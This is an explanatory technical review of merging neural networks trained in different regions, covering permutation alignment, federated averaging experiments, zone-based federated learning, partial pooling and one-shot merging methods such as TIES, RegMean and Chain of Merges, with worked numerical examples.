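The loss of a neural network has many separate low areas, so a loss barrier can lie between two equally good models. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) measures the barrier's height as the highest loss on the straight line between the models' parameters minus the mean of the two models' losses. A barrier of zero means that any weighted average of the two models has a loss no higher than that mean.

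Barriers can arise even without regional differences, because the order of the hidden units, which compute a network's intermediate values, is arbitrary within a layer. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units. Each multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, and the network outputs a weighted sum of the two. In model A, the input weights are 1 and −1, and so are the output weights. One unit handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones, and the output always equals the input. Model B has the same two units in the opposite order, so its input and output weights are both −1 and 1. The two models behave identically, but every weight in one is the negative of the corresponding weight in the other. Averaging them therefore makes every weight zero, and the merged model outputs zero for every input.

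Swapping B's units before averaging solves the problem completely. In a large network the right order is hard to find. By Ainsworth and colleagues' count, the standard image network ResNet50 has about 10^55109 equivalent orderings. They offer three ways to search:

- Matching by activity runs the same inputs through both models and pairs the units that respond most alike. Standard algorithms solve this exactly and quickly, but someone has to supply the inputs.
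- Matching by weights pairs units whose weights are similar. It needs no data, which suits regions that cannot share any. Finding the best match across several layers at once is computationally intractable, so the algorithm improves one layer at a time, which usually takes seconds to a few minutes.
- Learned matching adjusts the ordering by training, so as to reduce the loss of the averaged model itself. It gave the best results at by far the highest computing cost.

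With such matching, they removed the barrier between two image networks trained on the same small photographs from different random starts. On the much larger ImageNet collection, the barrier shrank but did not disappear. They also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect. The structure of the network therefore does not guarantee that alignment will work. It works because ordinary training tends to find solutions that can be aligned.

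Regional differences add a problem that reordering units cannot solve. Guha and Smith point out that models trained at sites with different data may learn different features. If the rainy-city model has a unit that detects droplets on the lens, the dry-city model may have no matching unit.

With more than two models, the order of operations matters too. Ainsworth and colleagues' procedure for many models repeatedly aligns one model with the mean of all the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that the mean of models not yet aligned may be a bad network. In the two-unit example it is the all-zero network, which gives a third model nothing to align with. The paper proposes merging in pairs instead, so eight models become four, then two, then one. This takes more computation, but each alignment uses a working model as its reference.

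A shared starting model makes much of this unnecessary. If both cities begin with the same trained network, unit 17 is initially identical in both models, and moderate further training usually leaves the two copies with similar functions. The weights also stay closer together, which makes the quadratic approximation to the loss used in Fisher merging more plausible.

The benefit reaches only the layers that were shared. Ambekar, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2026), in *The Mean is the Mirage*, consider hospitals that start from the same pretrained encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into features, but train the final classifying layer from scratch. They measured the angle between the weights of models trained on photographs, cartoons and sketches. It was small in the early layers, grew with depth and was largest in the final layer. When two weight vectors of equal length are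 at an angle θ, their average is cos(θ/2) times as long, which is 71 per cent of the length at 90 degrees and 50 per cent at 120 degrees. For K vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, the average shrinks as models are added, keeping 1/√K of the length, or a fifth for 25 models.

This shrinkage doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. Halving every weight in a final layer that has no constant terms makes the predictions less confident but leaves the top-scoring answer unchanged. Accuracy falls when the average also points in a wrong direction, or when the weights for some answers shrink more than those for others. Ambekar and colleagues treat the shrinkage as lost signal. To remedy it, they give the encoder and the final layer separate merging weights, which the system resets for each batch of new images according to how confident each local model is.

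### Limits that apply to every merging method

Some combinations of models fail no matter how engineers merge them, which the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls merging collapse. According to the survey, this collapse is hardly predicted by the rate of sign conflicts, where training has pushed the same weight in opposite directions in different models. The survey recommends comparing the models' internal representations before merging and choosing a diagnostic that suits the merging method, since what predicts success for one method may not for another.

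*An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) gives a geometric argument that suggests why representations matter. When every local model receives the same input, each model's list of hidden values can be treated as a point in space. If the largest distance between any two of these points is Δ, the merged model's point must be at least Δ/2 from one of that pair, whatever merging weights are used. Its squared distance from the local model it matches worst is therefore at least Δ²/4.

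The best compromise gets worse as models are added, even if the new models are no further away than the earlier ones. If all the models are a distance Δ apart, the smallest achievable worst-case squared distance is Δ²/4 for two models, Δ²/3 for three and 0.45Δ² for ten. Jung's theorem guarantees that it stays below Δ²/2 for any number of models. The paper uses this ceiling to decide whether a set of models can be merged within a given tolerance. This assumes there are no loss barriers between the models, so that merging can reach the best point. The distance is also only a proxy for what users care about, because a merged model may reach the right answer through different hidden values.

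*A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (2026) bounds the merged model's excess error in terms of two quantities. The first is the model's stability, roughly how much its weights would change if the training data changed slightly. The second is the slope of the loss at those weights, which is zero at an optimum. In the two-city example, the total loss has a slope of 80 at the plain average and 0 at the joint optimum. Averaging more models generally improves stability because each training example then has less influence on the result. But it doesn't necessarily reduce the slope, and may increase it if the added regions have different optima.

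### Partial pooling

All these methods look for one set of weights to use everywhere. If a quantity such as the average yield of a field really differs between regions, partial pooling can give each region its own estimate instead:

estimate = B × (local average) + (1 − B) × (overall average), with B = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of local observations, σ² is the variance of single observations within a region, and τ² is the variance of the true values across regions. Suppose τ² = 4 and σ² = 36, the overall average is 10, and one region's average is 16.

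| Local observations | Weight on local data | Estimate | Expected squared error: local average alone | Overall average alone | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10.6 | 36 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 36 | 0.8 | 14.8 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |

With a single observation, a region's own estimate is so noisy that it is better to rely almost entirely on the other regions. With nine observations, the two sources are equally reliable, and combining them halves the expected error. A region with no data receives the overall average. Each source is weighted in proportion to the inverse of its variance, so more precise sources count for more. Fisher merging applies the same principle when it weights by curvature.

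The errors in the table are averages over many regions whose true values scatter around a common mean, and they assume that this mean and both variances are known. Pooling can still make an individual region's estimate worse. If an unusual region has a true value of 22 and nine observations, its pooled estimate will be 16 on average, which is 6 too low, whereas the mean of its own observations would be right on average. With more data from the region, the formula would give those observations more weight. With only two or three regions, τ² is hard to estimate, and so is the right amount of pooling.

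### The Gaia Network proposal

In *Gaia Network*, Kaufmann and Leventov (2023) propose connecting probabilistic models all over the world in this way. Each model would describe one thing, such as a particular farm field, and exchange estimates with related models. They present the network as a route to the Open Agency Architecture, a plan by a researcher known as Davidad to check AI systems' actions against a detailed simulation of the world. Their most concrete examples come from farming.

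Their follow-up, *Gaia Network: An Illustrated Primer* (2024), describes how a plant geneticist might use the network to test a new strain of maize. Her model contains unknown quantities, such as the strain's average yield, and she links each one to an entry in a shared dictionary. The network returns a pooled distribution, a range of plausible values based on earlier studies. Her model updates that range with her own harvests and sends the result back, while the harvest data stay with her. Broader models, such as those of global food supply, can then use the result.

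The dictionary establishes which number in one model corresponds to which number in another, as aligning hidden units does for neural networks. This is why the primer assumes models whose parameters have names and leaves neural networks to a later article. Parameters with the same name may still differ in meaning, since two farms may measure "soil health" differently.

Each participant would choose how much weight to give every study, so two participants could receive different pooled values for the same quantity. Kaufmann and Leventov expect the network to converge on the truth as new data reveal errors and participants learn to discount bad sources, but they call this argument heuristic and say they are still seeking direct evidence. They also acknowledge that a model too rigid to allow for the true explanation cannot learn it from any amount of data. Sharing estimates also risks double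 counting. If farm B starts from farm A's estimate and publishes its own result, anyone who pools the two estimates counts A's harvests twice unless the software subtracts the overlap.

Kaufmann's company, Digital Gaia, built a prototype called Fangorn in the first half of 2023. Its main partner was Savimbo, an organisation that manages community-led agroecology projects in Colombia. Each node represented one plot of land. The developers used GPT-4 to turn expert knowledge, scientific literature and field reports into a hierarchical model. The model combined the projects' self-reported data with public satellite data. A node estimated the model's parameters for its plot, predicted the plot's future state, recommended actions where the model allowed it, and shared its estimates with other nodes. Fangorn then assessed each project's past and expected performance, and these assessments were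 intended for donors and buyers of environmental credits.

Kaufmann says in the comments that the pilot validated the first stages of the plan, in which farmers benefit immediately from the published literature and their results then improve the estimates for others. He adds that users keep asking for a finished product. The pilot is evidence that such a system can be built and that some users liked it. It is unclear how much pooling improved the estimates, because neither post gives forecast errors or compares the pooled estimates with separate models for each plot. The developers did not make Fangorn ready for production, citing a lack of funding. They also did not fully implement or test the scheme for pricing and rewarding contributions, or the trust models meant to filter out bad data. Kaufmann considers both unnecessary for a small, controlled pilot but relevant to wider use.

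The main objection in the comments is that the benefit of joining remains vague. One reader found the proposal very confusing and asked for a single concrete story, preferably one a real developer would recognise, in which someone building an AI tool runs into a specific problem that the network removes. The reader also pointed out that people could already build the suggested applications without the network. Leventov conceded that a network with few models would offer little or no advantage, and said he leaned towards building separate applications first and connecting them once they had grown. Kaufmann answered with his experience in agriculture, where he blames low investment in conservation on the lack of transparent, trusted measurement.

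In a comment under the primer, another reader asked how the network would keep bad actors from obtaining information they could use to do harm. The reply was that mechanisms to detect collusion and to model trust do not follow from the basic design and do not yet exist, and that developing them is "a research bet, not a 100% certainty".

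## Experiments in which regions train together and average repeatedly

The standard procedure for repeated averaging is federated averaging, which comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016).

### One round of federated averaging

Engineers choose three settings: C, the share of sites that take part in a round; E, the number of times each site goes through its own data; and B, the number of examples per training step. Suppose the dry city has 6,000 labelled images and the rainy city 2,000, with C = 1 (both cities take part), E = 5 and B = 50. A round then goes like this:

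1. The server sends both cities the current weights. One of them, say, is 1.0.
2. Each city trains on its own images. Five passes in steps of 50 images come to 5 × 6,000/50 = 600 steps in the dry city and 200 in the rainy one.
3. Each city sends back its new weights and keeps its images. The example weight is now 0.6 in the dry city and 1.8 in the rainy one.
4. The server averages the weights in proportion to the number of images: 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1.8 = 0.9. The next round starts from there.

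The dry city has more influence on the result because it has a larger share of the average and also takes more steps. At the other extreme, each city takes one step per round, using all its data at once. The average then equals one step of pooled training, but training needs a great many rounds.

### Photographs from five continents

The mammal experiment by Hsieh and colleagues is still useful because it compares a real geographic split with a random split of the same pictures. They trained GoogLeNet, an image network, using two methods that reduce communication. One was federated averaging with 20 local steps per round and equal shares for all sites. The other was a geo-distributed training algorithm in which a site sends a change in a weight only once the change reaches a threshold, initially 10 per cent of the weight's value.

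When the pictures were split among the sites at random, both methods were as accurate as full exchange, in which the sites share every update after every step. When each site held the pictures from its own continent, accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points with the geo-distributed algorithm and 3.2 with federated averaging. With 13 sites, one per subcontinent, it fell by 5.2 and 5.5 points respectively. The test pictures were a random 5 per cent of the whole collection, so these figures measure one model's accuracy on the worldwide mix. They don't measure its accuracy on each continent, or on a continent it had never seen.

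Artificial splits reduced accuracy far more. The researchers divided CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, among five sites, giving each site two whole classes. They tried four networks with three algorithms, the third being Deep Gradient Compression, which sends only the largest updates. Accuracy fell by 3 to 74 points.

The top of that range is misleading. It comes from a network called ResNet20 under Deep Gradient Compression, which scored 10 per cent, no better than guessing, and did so on the random split as well. The next largest loss, 69 points, was GoogLeNet's under the same algorithm. That run did work on random data, but with a shorter warm-up phase the loss on the artificial split was only about 3 points. The worst figures therefore mix the effect of uneven data with training that was unstable anyway. Federated averaging on the network AlexNet gives a cleaner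 picture:

| Local steps per round | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, two classes per site |
|---|---|---|
| Full exchange | 74.9% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 73.7% | 62.8% |
| 20 | 73.4% | 59.4% |
| 200 | 73.7% | 53.2% |
| 1,000 | 73.4% | 23.9% |

Long stretches of local training are harmful only when the sites' data differ, as the theory of client drift predicts.

Natural splits hurt accuracy less mainly because they only partly separate the classes. Most continents have some pictures of every mammal, so training there still penalises mistakes on all 41. A site with only two of ten classes can reduce its local error by never predicting the other eight. Subcontinents fall in between, because for a typical mammal, 5 of the 13 hold less than 1 per cent of its pictures. But moving from continents to subcontinents also raised the number of sites, so it doesn't isolate the effect of missing classes. Hsieh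 and colleagues tested this effect more directly by sorting only part of CIFAR-10 by class and spreading the rest at random. With 40 per cent sorted, the three algorithms lost 1.5 to 3.0 points of accuracy, and they lost more as the sorted share rose.

The damage extends beyond the final layer, where a network chooses among the classes. In a face-recognition experiment, two sites trained on photographs of different people. The test asked whether two pictures showed the same person and used people who were not in the training data, so it did not depend on the trained classes. Both federated averaging and the geo-distributed algorithm scored 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

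Models with similar weights can still behave differently. In another experiment, two sites each trained a model on 500 classes of the larger ImageNet collection with the geo-distributed algorithm. The models' weights differed by only 0.5 per cent on average, but their internal values for the same picture differed by 173 per cent. Each model recognised its own site's classes well and the other's very poorly.

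### Batch normalization

When the sites shared every update, AlexNet kept its accuracy, but ResNet20's accuracy fell from 83.7 per cent on the random split to 44.3 per cent on the artificial one. Hsieh and colleagues traced this to batch normalization, a common layer that keeps a network's internal values on a standard scale. During training, it subtracts the mean of the current batch of examples and divides by the batch's standard deviation. After training, it normally uses estimates of the overall mean and standard deviation instead.

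Suppose the images have an average brightness of 180 in the dry city and 100 in the rainy one. Ignoring the division step, subtracting the local mean turns a brightness of 140 into −40 during training in the dry city and +40 in the rainy one. The finished model subtracts the overall mean of 140 and gets 0, a value that neither city's training associated with such an image. Hsieh and colleagues found that, in a small network trained at two sites, the first layer's batch means differed between sites by 6 to 61 per cent on the artificial split, compared with 1 to 5 per cent on the random one.

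More communication cannot fix this, because each site still computes its means from its own examples. Larger batches don't help either, since a larger sample of dry streets still includes no rainy ones. Group normalization solves the problem by computing a mean and variance for each image separately, over small groups of the network's internal channels, so the result doesn't depend on the other examples in the batch. With group normalization and full exchange, the small network scored 79.2 per cent on the artificial split, as high as on the random one.

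Client drift remained with group normalization. Federated averaging still lost 8.9 points, compared with 28.7 under batch normalization, and the geo-distributed algorithm lost 14.4 instead of 25.1. The evidence for group normalization comes from one small network, with a group size the researchers had tuned for that network. They used the mammal photographs only with GoogLeNet, which is not among the batch-normalized networks they list, so it is still unclear how much a real geographic split harms networks that use batch normalization.

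### Testing a model in another region

How often regions need to communicate depends on how much their data differ, which engineers may not know in advance. SkewScout, also by Hsieh and colleagues, measures the effect of these differences during training. Every 500 training steps or so, it sends one region's current model to another region and tests it there on a sample of the local training data. Only the model and its score pass between regions. SkewScout then subtracts the model's accuracy in the other region from its accuracy at home. If the dry-city model is right 90 per cent of the time at home and 60 per cent in the rainy city, the drop is 30 points.

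SkewScout then adjusts how much the regions communicate, trying to minimise

50 × max(0, drop − 0.05) + (data sent ÷ size of the whole model)

A drop of up to 5 points adds no penalty. Suppose one setting produces a drop of 8 points and sends a tenth of the model, while another produces a drop of 4 points and sends four tenths. The first has a total penalty of 50 × 0.03 + 0.1 = 1.6 and the second has 0.4, so SkewScout selects the second setting, which communicates more.

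SkewScout, used with the geo-distributed algorithm on CIFAR-10, matched the accuracy of full exchange with 9.6 times less communication on the most uneven data and 34.1 times less on the least uneven. It needed 1.1 to 1.5 times as much communication as the best settings, which the researchers found by trying every option in advance.

The test detects any kind of difference between regions, including concept shift, but the response works only where more communication improves accuracy. If a model does badly in the next city because the traffic law is different there, frequent averaging will produce a model that compromises between the two laws. The measured drop in accuracy can then indicate that the regions need separate models or another input.

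### Groups of regions and personal models

Clustered federated learning sorts sites into groups and trains one model per group. Some methods group sites whose updates are similar. In another method, IFCA, the server sends out several models and each site trains the one that fits its data best. Personalised federated learning gives every site its own model, for instance by mixing local weights with shared ones or by keeping some layers local.

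In *CAEFL*, Xu, Michala and Trinder (2022) group updates by conditions rather than by site. A car would tag its updates with what its sensors detect, such as rain or side wind, and the server would combine updates with matching tags. For rain and side wind together, it would merge the updates from both conditions into a new model. Their motivating examples are about driving, but they tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. It beat ordinary federated learning by an average of 7 to 10 per cent on the digits and 2 per cent on the clothing, but these results are little evidence of how it would perform in real weather.

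*Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure*, a 2026 paper on multi-centre healthcare research, reports that 24 of 25 centres got a better model with a personalised method called FedMAP than by training alone. The paper also compared FedMAP with pooled training, but not with a single federated model, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from personalisation and how much from sharing.

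### ZoneFL: merging and splitting zones

*Zone-based Federated Learning for Mobile Sensing Data* (Jiang, On and colleagues, 2023) presents ZoneFL, a system that trains a separate model for each geographic zone. A phone contributes to the model of every zone where it has collected data, and switches models as its owner moves between zones.

ZoneFL can merge and split zones during training. To test a merger of two neighbouring zones, it averages their models, trains the result for one round on both zones' data and compares it with the separate models. It merges the zones only if the joint model has a lower error in both, and if several neighbours qualify, it picks the one with the greatest total gain. To split a merged zone, ZoneFL takes a part where the shared model does worse than average, trains a model for that part alone and separates the part if the new model has a lower error there.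 Jiang and colleagues proved that finding the best division of the map is computationally intractable, so the system checks a few candidates at a time.

A second algorithm keeps the borders fixed and shares updates across them. Each neighbour computes how its own data would change the zone's model, and the zone adds a weighted average of these changes to its own. Neighbours whose changes point in a similar direction get more weight, but the formula limits how much the weights can differ, so a conflicting change is never excluded entirely. With two neighbours, even one whose change points in exactly the opposite direction keeps at least 27 per cent of the weight, and a sole neighbour always gets all of it.

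Jiang and colleagues compared ZoneFL with a single global federated model. On data from 51 phone users in nine zones, fixed zones raised the accuracy of recognising activities such as walking and cycling from 65.27 to 69.63 per cent. On workout records from several countries, fixed zones reduced the root mean squared error in predicting heart rate, a measure that counts large mistakes more heavily, from 21.20 to 19.86, or about 6 per cent. They beat the global model in five of six countries and did slightly worse in Spain. With shared updates, ZoneFL beat the global model in all six, by up to 11.89 per cent in Poland.

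The figures for merges and splits are harder to interpret. Merges reduced the heart-rate error from 23.79 to 21.44 on average, and splits reduced it from 23.04 to 20.71. But ZoneFL carries out a merge or split only after a test has shown an improvement, so the averages were bound to improve. The comparison also omits an important alternative, a global model that receives the location as an input. Such a model could, in principle, learn what is special about each zone. Jiang and colleagues rejected that option because it would enlarge the model and might reveal users' movements, but they did not test its accuracy.

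They also ran ZoneFL for four months with 63 users in an area of more than 20,000 square kilometres. Nine zones became seven after several merges and splits. In the most striking merge, a zone with an error of 44.53 joined one with an error of 11.86, and the joint model's error was 10.84. The researchers attribute the gain to a shortage of users and data in the original zones, a situation in which partial pooling also helps most. The field study shows that the system runs on ordinary phones and that each zone's server carries a little over a third of a global server's load. It didn't measure how accurate a global model would have been for the same 63 people.

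### SGFusion: choosing partners by similarity

Neighbouring zones are not necessarily the most similar. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *SGFusion*, therefore let a zone learn from any other zone in the same country, with a preference for those whose data look alike. Their system works as follows:

1. Phones report how often each heart-rate range occurs in their data, and each zone averages these reports.
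2. A central server measures the distance between every two zones' averages and arranges the zones in a tree, with similar zones on nearby branches. It improves the tree by repeatedly rearranging branches at random. It always keeps a change that reduces the total distance and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, so as not to get stuck.
3. In each round, every zone draws a few partners at random from the tree, with closer branches more likely to supply them.
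4. The zone adds its partners' updates to its own, using the same similarity weights as ZoneFL.

In Poland, for example, the Lublin zone in the east has a 29.3 per cent chance of sharing its update with West Pomerania in the north-west, which ZoneFL's rule for neighbours would never allow.

The experiment used heart-rate records from 115 zones in Norway, Spain, the United States, Thailand, France and Poland. The baselines included a single federated model, zones trained in isolation, ZoneFL's sharing between neighbours, and two clustering methods that ignore location, IFCA and FedSEM. The two strongest were ZoneFL's sharing and DELTA-Z, an adaptation of a method that selects participants to make their updates less varied. SGFusion had lower error than each of these two in 77 zones and higher error in the other 38. The average improvement at country level was 3.23 per cent.

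Part of that advantage could come from using a different number of partners. Nguyen and colleagues checked this with a version that used as many partners as ZoneFL. Their country results add up to 72 zones where this version beat ZoneFL and 43 where it lost, while two equally good methods would each win about half. Choosing partners by similarity therefore seems to help in itself, though a count of wins doesn't show how large they were.

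Sharing also has a drawback in theory. For strongly convex losses, the bound on a zone's error contains a term that does not shrink with more training. This term grows with the distance between the zones' best weights and with the chance of drawing other zones as partners. SGFusion keeps this term small by rarely drawing dissimilar zones, but it measures similarity only by how often each heart rate occurs. Two zones could have the same distribution of heart rates while their residents responded quite differently to the same hill, and the tree would still pair them.

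### Pretrained models and recent experiments

The networks in the 2020 experiments are old, and many newer projects start from a model already trained on a large general collection. In recent work, the gap between federated and pooled training is often small. In *Med-MMFL* (2026), a benchmark of federated learning on several types of medical data, it was typically below 1 to 1.5 per cent, and some federated methods beat pooled training. On one collection of chest X-rays, however, pooled training was almost 7 per cent more accurate than the best federated method.

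Plain federated averaging also did unevenly in *Fed-IGTD* (2026), which split small tables of data among five simulated sites:

| Dataset | Pooled training | Federated averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 94.7% | 93.8% |
| Diabetes | 73.4% | 71.6% |
| German Credit | 78.0% | 74.9% |
| Wine Quality | 78.9% | 74.8% |
| Sonar | 85.1% | 74.8% |

For Sonar and German Credit, the gap was even larger on a score that counts every class equally, so accuracy alone can hide errors on rarer classes. These comparisons use pooled training as the baseline and don't include a random split across the same five sites. Some of the loss may therefore come from dividing a small dataset rather than from differences between the sites.

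*Fed-IGTD* split its data artificially, using a single number, α, to set how unevenly the classes were distributed across sites. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) warns that tests with one fixed α can make training look easier than it is on real sites. In the mammal experiment, the real split was the easier one, but Hsieh and colleagues' artificial split gave each class to a single site, while *Fed-IGTD* used a moderate setting. Artificial splits can thus be too harsh or too mild. The review recommends natural splits for the main result and artificial ones for controlled analysis.

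Data from different sites can look very different without making training difficult. *Federated Dataset Simulation* (2026) uses pretrained image models to sort pictures into simulated sites by appearance or content, without using class labels. It separately measures how much the sites' data differ and how much harder training becomes. For example, images of snow and desert might look very different but cause little trouble if the same features identify a road in both.

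Federated averaging can make even a well-trained model worse. In a preliminary test for *FedReplay* (2025), a system for agriculture, researchers fine-tuned a classifier on the full dataset, then continued training it with federated averaging across sites with dissimilar data. Its accuracy dropped sharply, which they attribute to conflicting updates from the sites.

In *On the Effectiveness of Adaptation Strategies for VLM-Based Federated Learning*, Lösche, Büyüktaş and colleagues (2026) adapted CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text, to satellite pictures. They simulated eight sites, one each for Austria, Belgium, Finland, Ireland, Lithuania, Serbia, Portugal and Switzerland. The countries differ in how common each type of land cover is and in what it looks like.

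Lösche and colleagues compared several ways of adapting the model. The sites could train and exchange all its weights, only the part that processes images or the part that processes text, a small set of added weights, or just 61 learned vectors placed before the name of each class in the model's input. Exchanging fewer weights means sending less data and preserving more of the original model, but it also limits how well the model can adjust to unfamiliar pictures. They then tested the adapted models on two other satellite collections and on ordinary photographs, to see whether earlier abilities had been lost. They found trade-offs between performance on the training task, performance on other collections and resource use, and recommend choosing a method according to which matters most. They ranked the methods under one geographic split. To measure how much that split reduces a pretrained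 model's accuracy, they would also have to mix the same pictures at random among the eight sites, as Hsieh and colleagues did with the mammal pictures.

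## Experiments in which finished local models are merged once

Repeated averaging works only if the sites stay in contact throughout training, which is often impossible. A hospital may have finished training its model last year, or a company may have bought a rival's fleet along with its software. In such cases, engineers have to merge the finished models as they are.

Most experiments on this kind of merging start all the local models from the same pretrained network, because models with different starting points may have a loss barrier between them. Few compare the merged model with one trained on the same data pooled together, and few use real regions.

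### Adding up the changes and voting on their signs

When local models share a base, engineers can subtract the base model's weights from each local model's weights. The difference, known as a task vector, is what training in that region changed. Task arithmetic adds up these changes, multiplies the sum by a scale λ, and adds the result to the base:

merged weights = base weights + λ × (change₁ + change₂ + … + change_K)

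If λ is 1/K, the result is the plain average. A larger λ preserves more of what each region learned by itself, but it overshoots where the regions learned the same thing. If five regions each raise a weight by 0.5, adding their changes at full strength (λ = 1) raises it by 2.5.

Regions may also push a weight in opposite directions. TIES, a method from 2023, first sets each model's smallest changes to zero, on the assumption that they hardly matter. For each weight it then picks the sign with the larger total change behind it, and averages only the changes with that sign. Suppose the company with the dry and rainy cities has added a snowy one, and training has changed three of the weights as follows:

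| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry city's change | +0.60 | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Rainy city's change | +0.40 | +0.60 | +0.02 |
| Snowy city's change | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Plain average | +0.50 | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| TIES | +0.50 | +0.70 | +0.90 |

The cities agree on weight 1, so TIES gives the plain average. Only the dry city changed weight 3 by more than a tiny amount. Plain averaging cuts that change to about a third, whereas TIES drops the other two cities' tiny changes and keeps the dry city's in full.

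Weight 2 has a sign conflict. The positive changes, 0.8 and 0.6, add up to 1.4, which outweighs the negative change of 0.5, so TIES averages the positive changes and discards the snowy city's. This is harmless if the −0.5 was an accident of training. If it made the cars brake earlier on ice, the merged model has lost the snowy city's most useful contribution.

### Matching the output of each layer

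RegMean compares what the models do instead of comparing their weights directly. Most of the weights in a modern network belong to linear layers, which multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. For each linear layer, RegMean looks for merged weights W whose outputs are as close as possible to those of the local layers, each on its own region's inputs. It minimises

Σ ‖W Xₖ − Wₖ Xₖ‖²

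where the sum runs over the regions, Wₖ holds region k's weights and Xₖ the inputs that the layer receives there. The solution has an exact formula:

W = (Σ Wₖ Gₖ)(Σ Gₖ)⁻¹, with Gₖ = Xₖ Xₖᵀ

The matrix Gₖ measures how strongly each pair of inputs occurs together in region k. Each region therefore has to send this summary along with its weights, but none of its records.

For example, suppose a layer has one input for glare, which occurs only in the dry city, and another for droplets, which occur only in the rainy city. The dry-city model gives them weights of 2 and 1, and the rainy-city model gives them weights of 1 and 3. Plain averaging gives 1.5 and 2, which is wrong in both cities. RegMean takes the glare weight from the dry-city model and the droplet weight from the rainy-city model, and the merged weights of 2 and 3 reproduce each local layer's output exactly in its own city. If both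 inputs occurred in both cities, RegMean could only approximate the two layers.

However, RegMean calculates each layer's summary with the original local models. Once it has merged the first layer, the second receives different inputs from those used to calculate its summary. Buzzega, Salami and colleagues (2025) measured this mismatch in *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* and found that it grows sharply with depth and is worse in larger networks. Small errors can compound quickly. For example, if each of 12 layers shrank its signal by 5 per cent, only 54 per cent would be left at the end.

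Buzzega and colleagues' method, Chain of Merges, merges the models one layer at a time, from first to last. After merging each layer, it runs sample inputs through the merged version and uses the results to calculate the summaries for the next layer. It also gives more weight to models whose inputs at a layer are highly correlated with one another, which the researchers take as a sign that training has moved the model far from its base.

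This procedure fits each merged layer to the inputs it will actually get, but it doesn't undo errors from earlier layers. The target for the second layer is what each local layer would produce from the altered inputs, which may differ from what it produced in the original model. Merging also becomes less of a one-off exchange, because the second layer's summaries depend on the merged first layer. Either someone has to hold sample inputs from every region, or the regions have to exchange messages layer by layer.

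Buzzega and colleagues tested Chain of Merges on eight collections of images: cars, textures, traffic signs, scenes, handwritten digits, house numbers and two of land seen from above. The local models were trained from CLIP with LoRA, a technique that adjusts a network with a small set of added weights. With the smaller of two networks, the separate models averaged 84.0 per cent accuracy on their own collections, while the original CLIP model averaged 48.1. The merged model scored 61.4 with RegMean and 78.4 with Chain of Merges. RegMean used the whole training set for its summaries and Chain of Merges used only 500 examples per collection, so the advantage didn't come from more data.

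The advantage was smaller when training had adjusted all the weights (86.1 against RegMean's 79.8). In the larger network, another method, Iso-C, scored slightly higher (92.4 against 92.0). Buzzega and colleagues also tested the two parts of their method separately on the smaller LoRA models. The merged model reached 74 per cent of the separate models' accuracy with neither part, 86 per cent with recalculated inputs alone, 84 per cent with the extra weighting alone and 93 per cent with both.

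Regions that cannot share 500 examples per collection may manage with fewer, since accuracy levelled off at around 100. Chain of Merges still beat its rivals by 4 to 7 points when Buzzega and colleagues replaced the real examples with generated images. If regions can share labelled examples, a little joint training may improve accuracy more than a better merging method would. Fine-tuning on 500 examples per collection added 19.0 points to the best rival merge, but only 2.2 to Chain of Merges.

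### How far merging falls short of pooled training

Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *RegMean++*, developed a similar correction to RegMean, which recalculates the inputs one block of layers at a time. Unlike Buzzega and colleagues in their main comparison, they also trained one model on all eight collections together. Average accuracy with the smaller CLIP network was as follows:

| Method | Average accuracy |
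|---|---|
| A separate model for each collection | 90.3% |
| Pooled training | 88.6% |
| DOGE AM, which adapts to unlabelled test images | 85.8% |
| RegMean++ | 84.4% |
| RegMean | 82.4% |
| TIES | 71.9% |
| Fisher-weighted averaging | 70.3% |
| Task arithmetic | 67.5% |
| Plain average | 66.3% |

Pooled training beat every merge, outscoring the plain average by 22 points and RegMean++ by about 4. The choice of merging method therefore mattered far more here than the choice between pooling and a good merge.

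These gaps don't apply directly to cities or hospitals. Telling car models apart and reading house numbers are different tasks, whereas regional models usually do the same task under different conditions. In tests such as those of Buzzega and colleagues, the merged model is also given the collection each picture comes from, so it chooses only among that collection's classes. A model that serves two cities with different rules may not be given the city each input comes from.

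RegMean++ also depends on suitable data for its summaries. When Nguyen and colleagues calculated them from unrelated photographs, its accuracy fell from 84.4 to 65.5 per cent, slightly below that of plain averaging. A merging team that uses stock images because the hospitals won't supply any could therefore do the extra work and get a model no better than plain averaging would produce.

The ranking of methods changed again with language models. Nguyen and colleagues merged versions of Llama 3, Meta's open language model, specialised in instruction following, mathematics, several languages, coding and safety. At 8 billion weights, TIES averaged 48.8 points and the plain average 48.5, ahead of RegMean++ at 45.7. At 3 billion, RegMean++ did worse than both the plain average and the original RegMean.

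By contrast, Buzzega and colleagues found that a Llama model with 8 billion weights, merged using Chain of Merges, kept 99.8 per cent of the separate models' accuracy. Their six language datasets were closely related, and in most of them the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The two results suggest that the similarity of the tasks matters at least as much as the method, though the two teams used different models and kinds of fine-tuning.

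### Merging more models

Nguyen and colleagues also increased the number of merged models to 20, adding four image tasks at a time. The plain average, task arithmetic, TIES and Fisher-weighted averaging became noticeably less accurate as tasks were added, while RegMean and RegMean++ stayed fairly accurate. This fits the geometric argument that even the best compromise gets worse with more models. But they added the tasks in a fixed order, so the results don't separate the effect of merging more models from that of which tasks came later.

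In a second test, the researchers merged four models, then merged the result with the next four, and so on up to 20. A company that expands into new cities every year would merge its models in much the same way, since merging them all again each time is expensive. On average across five merging orders, RegMean++ was the most accurate method at every stage after the first, and its merged models lost less accuracy on the early tasks than RegMean's did.

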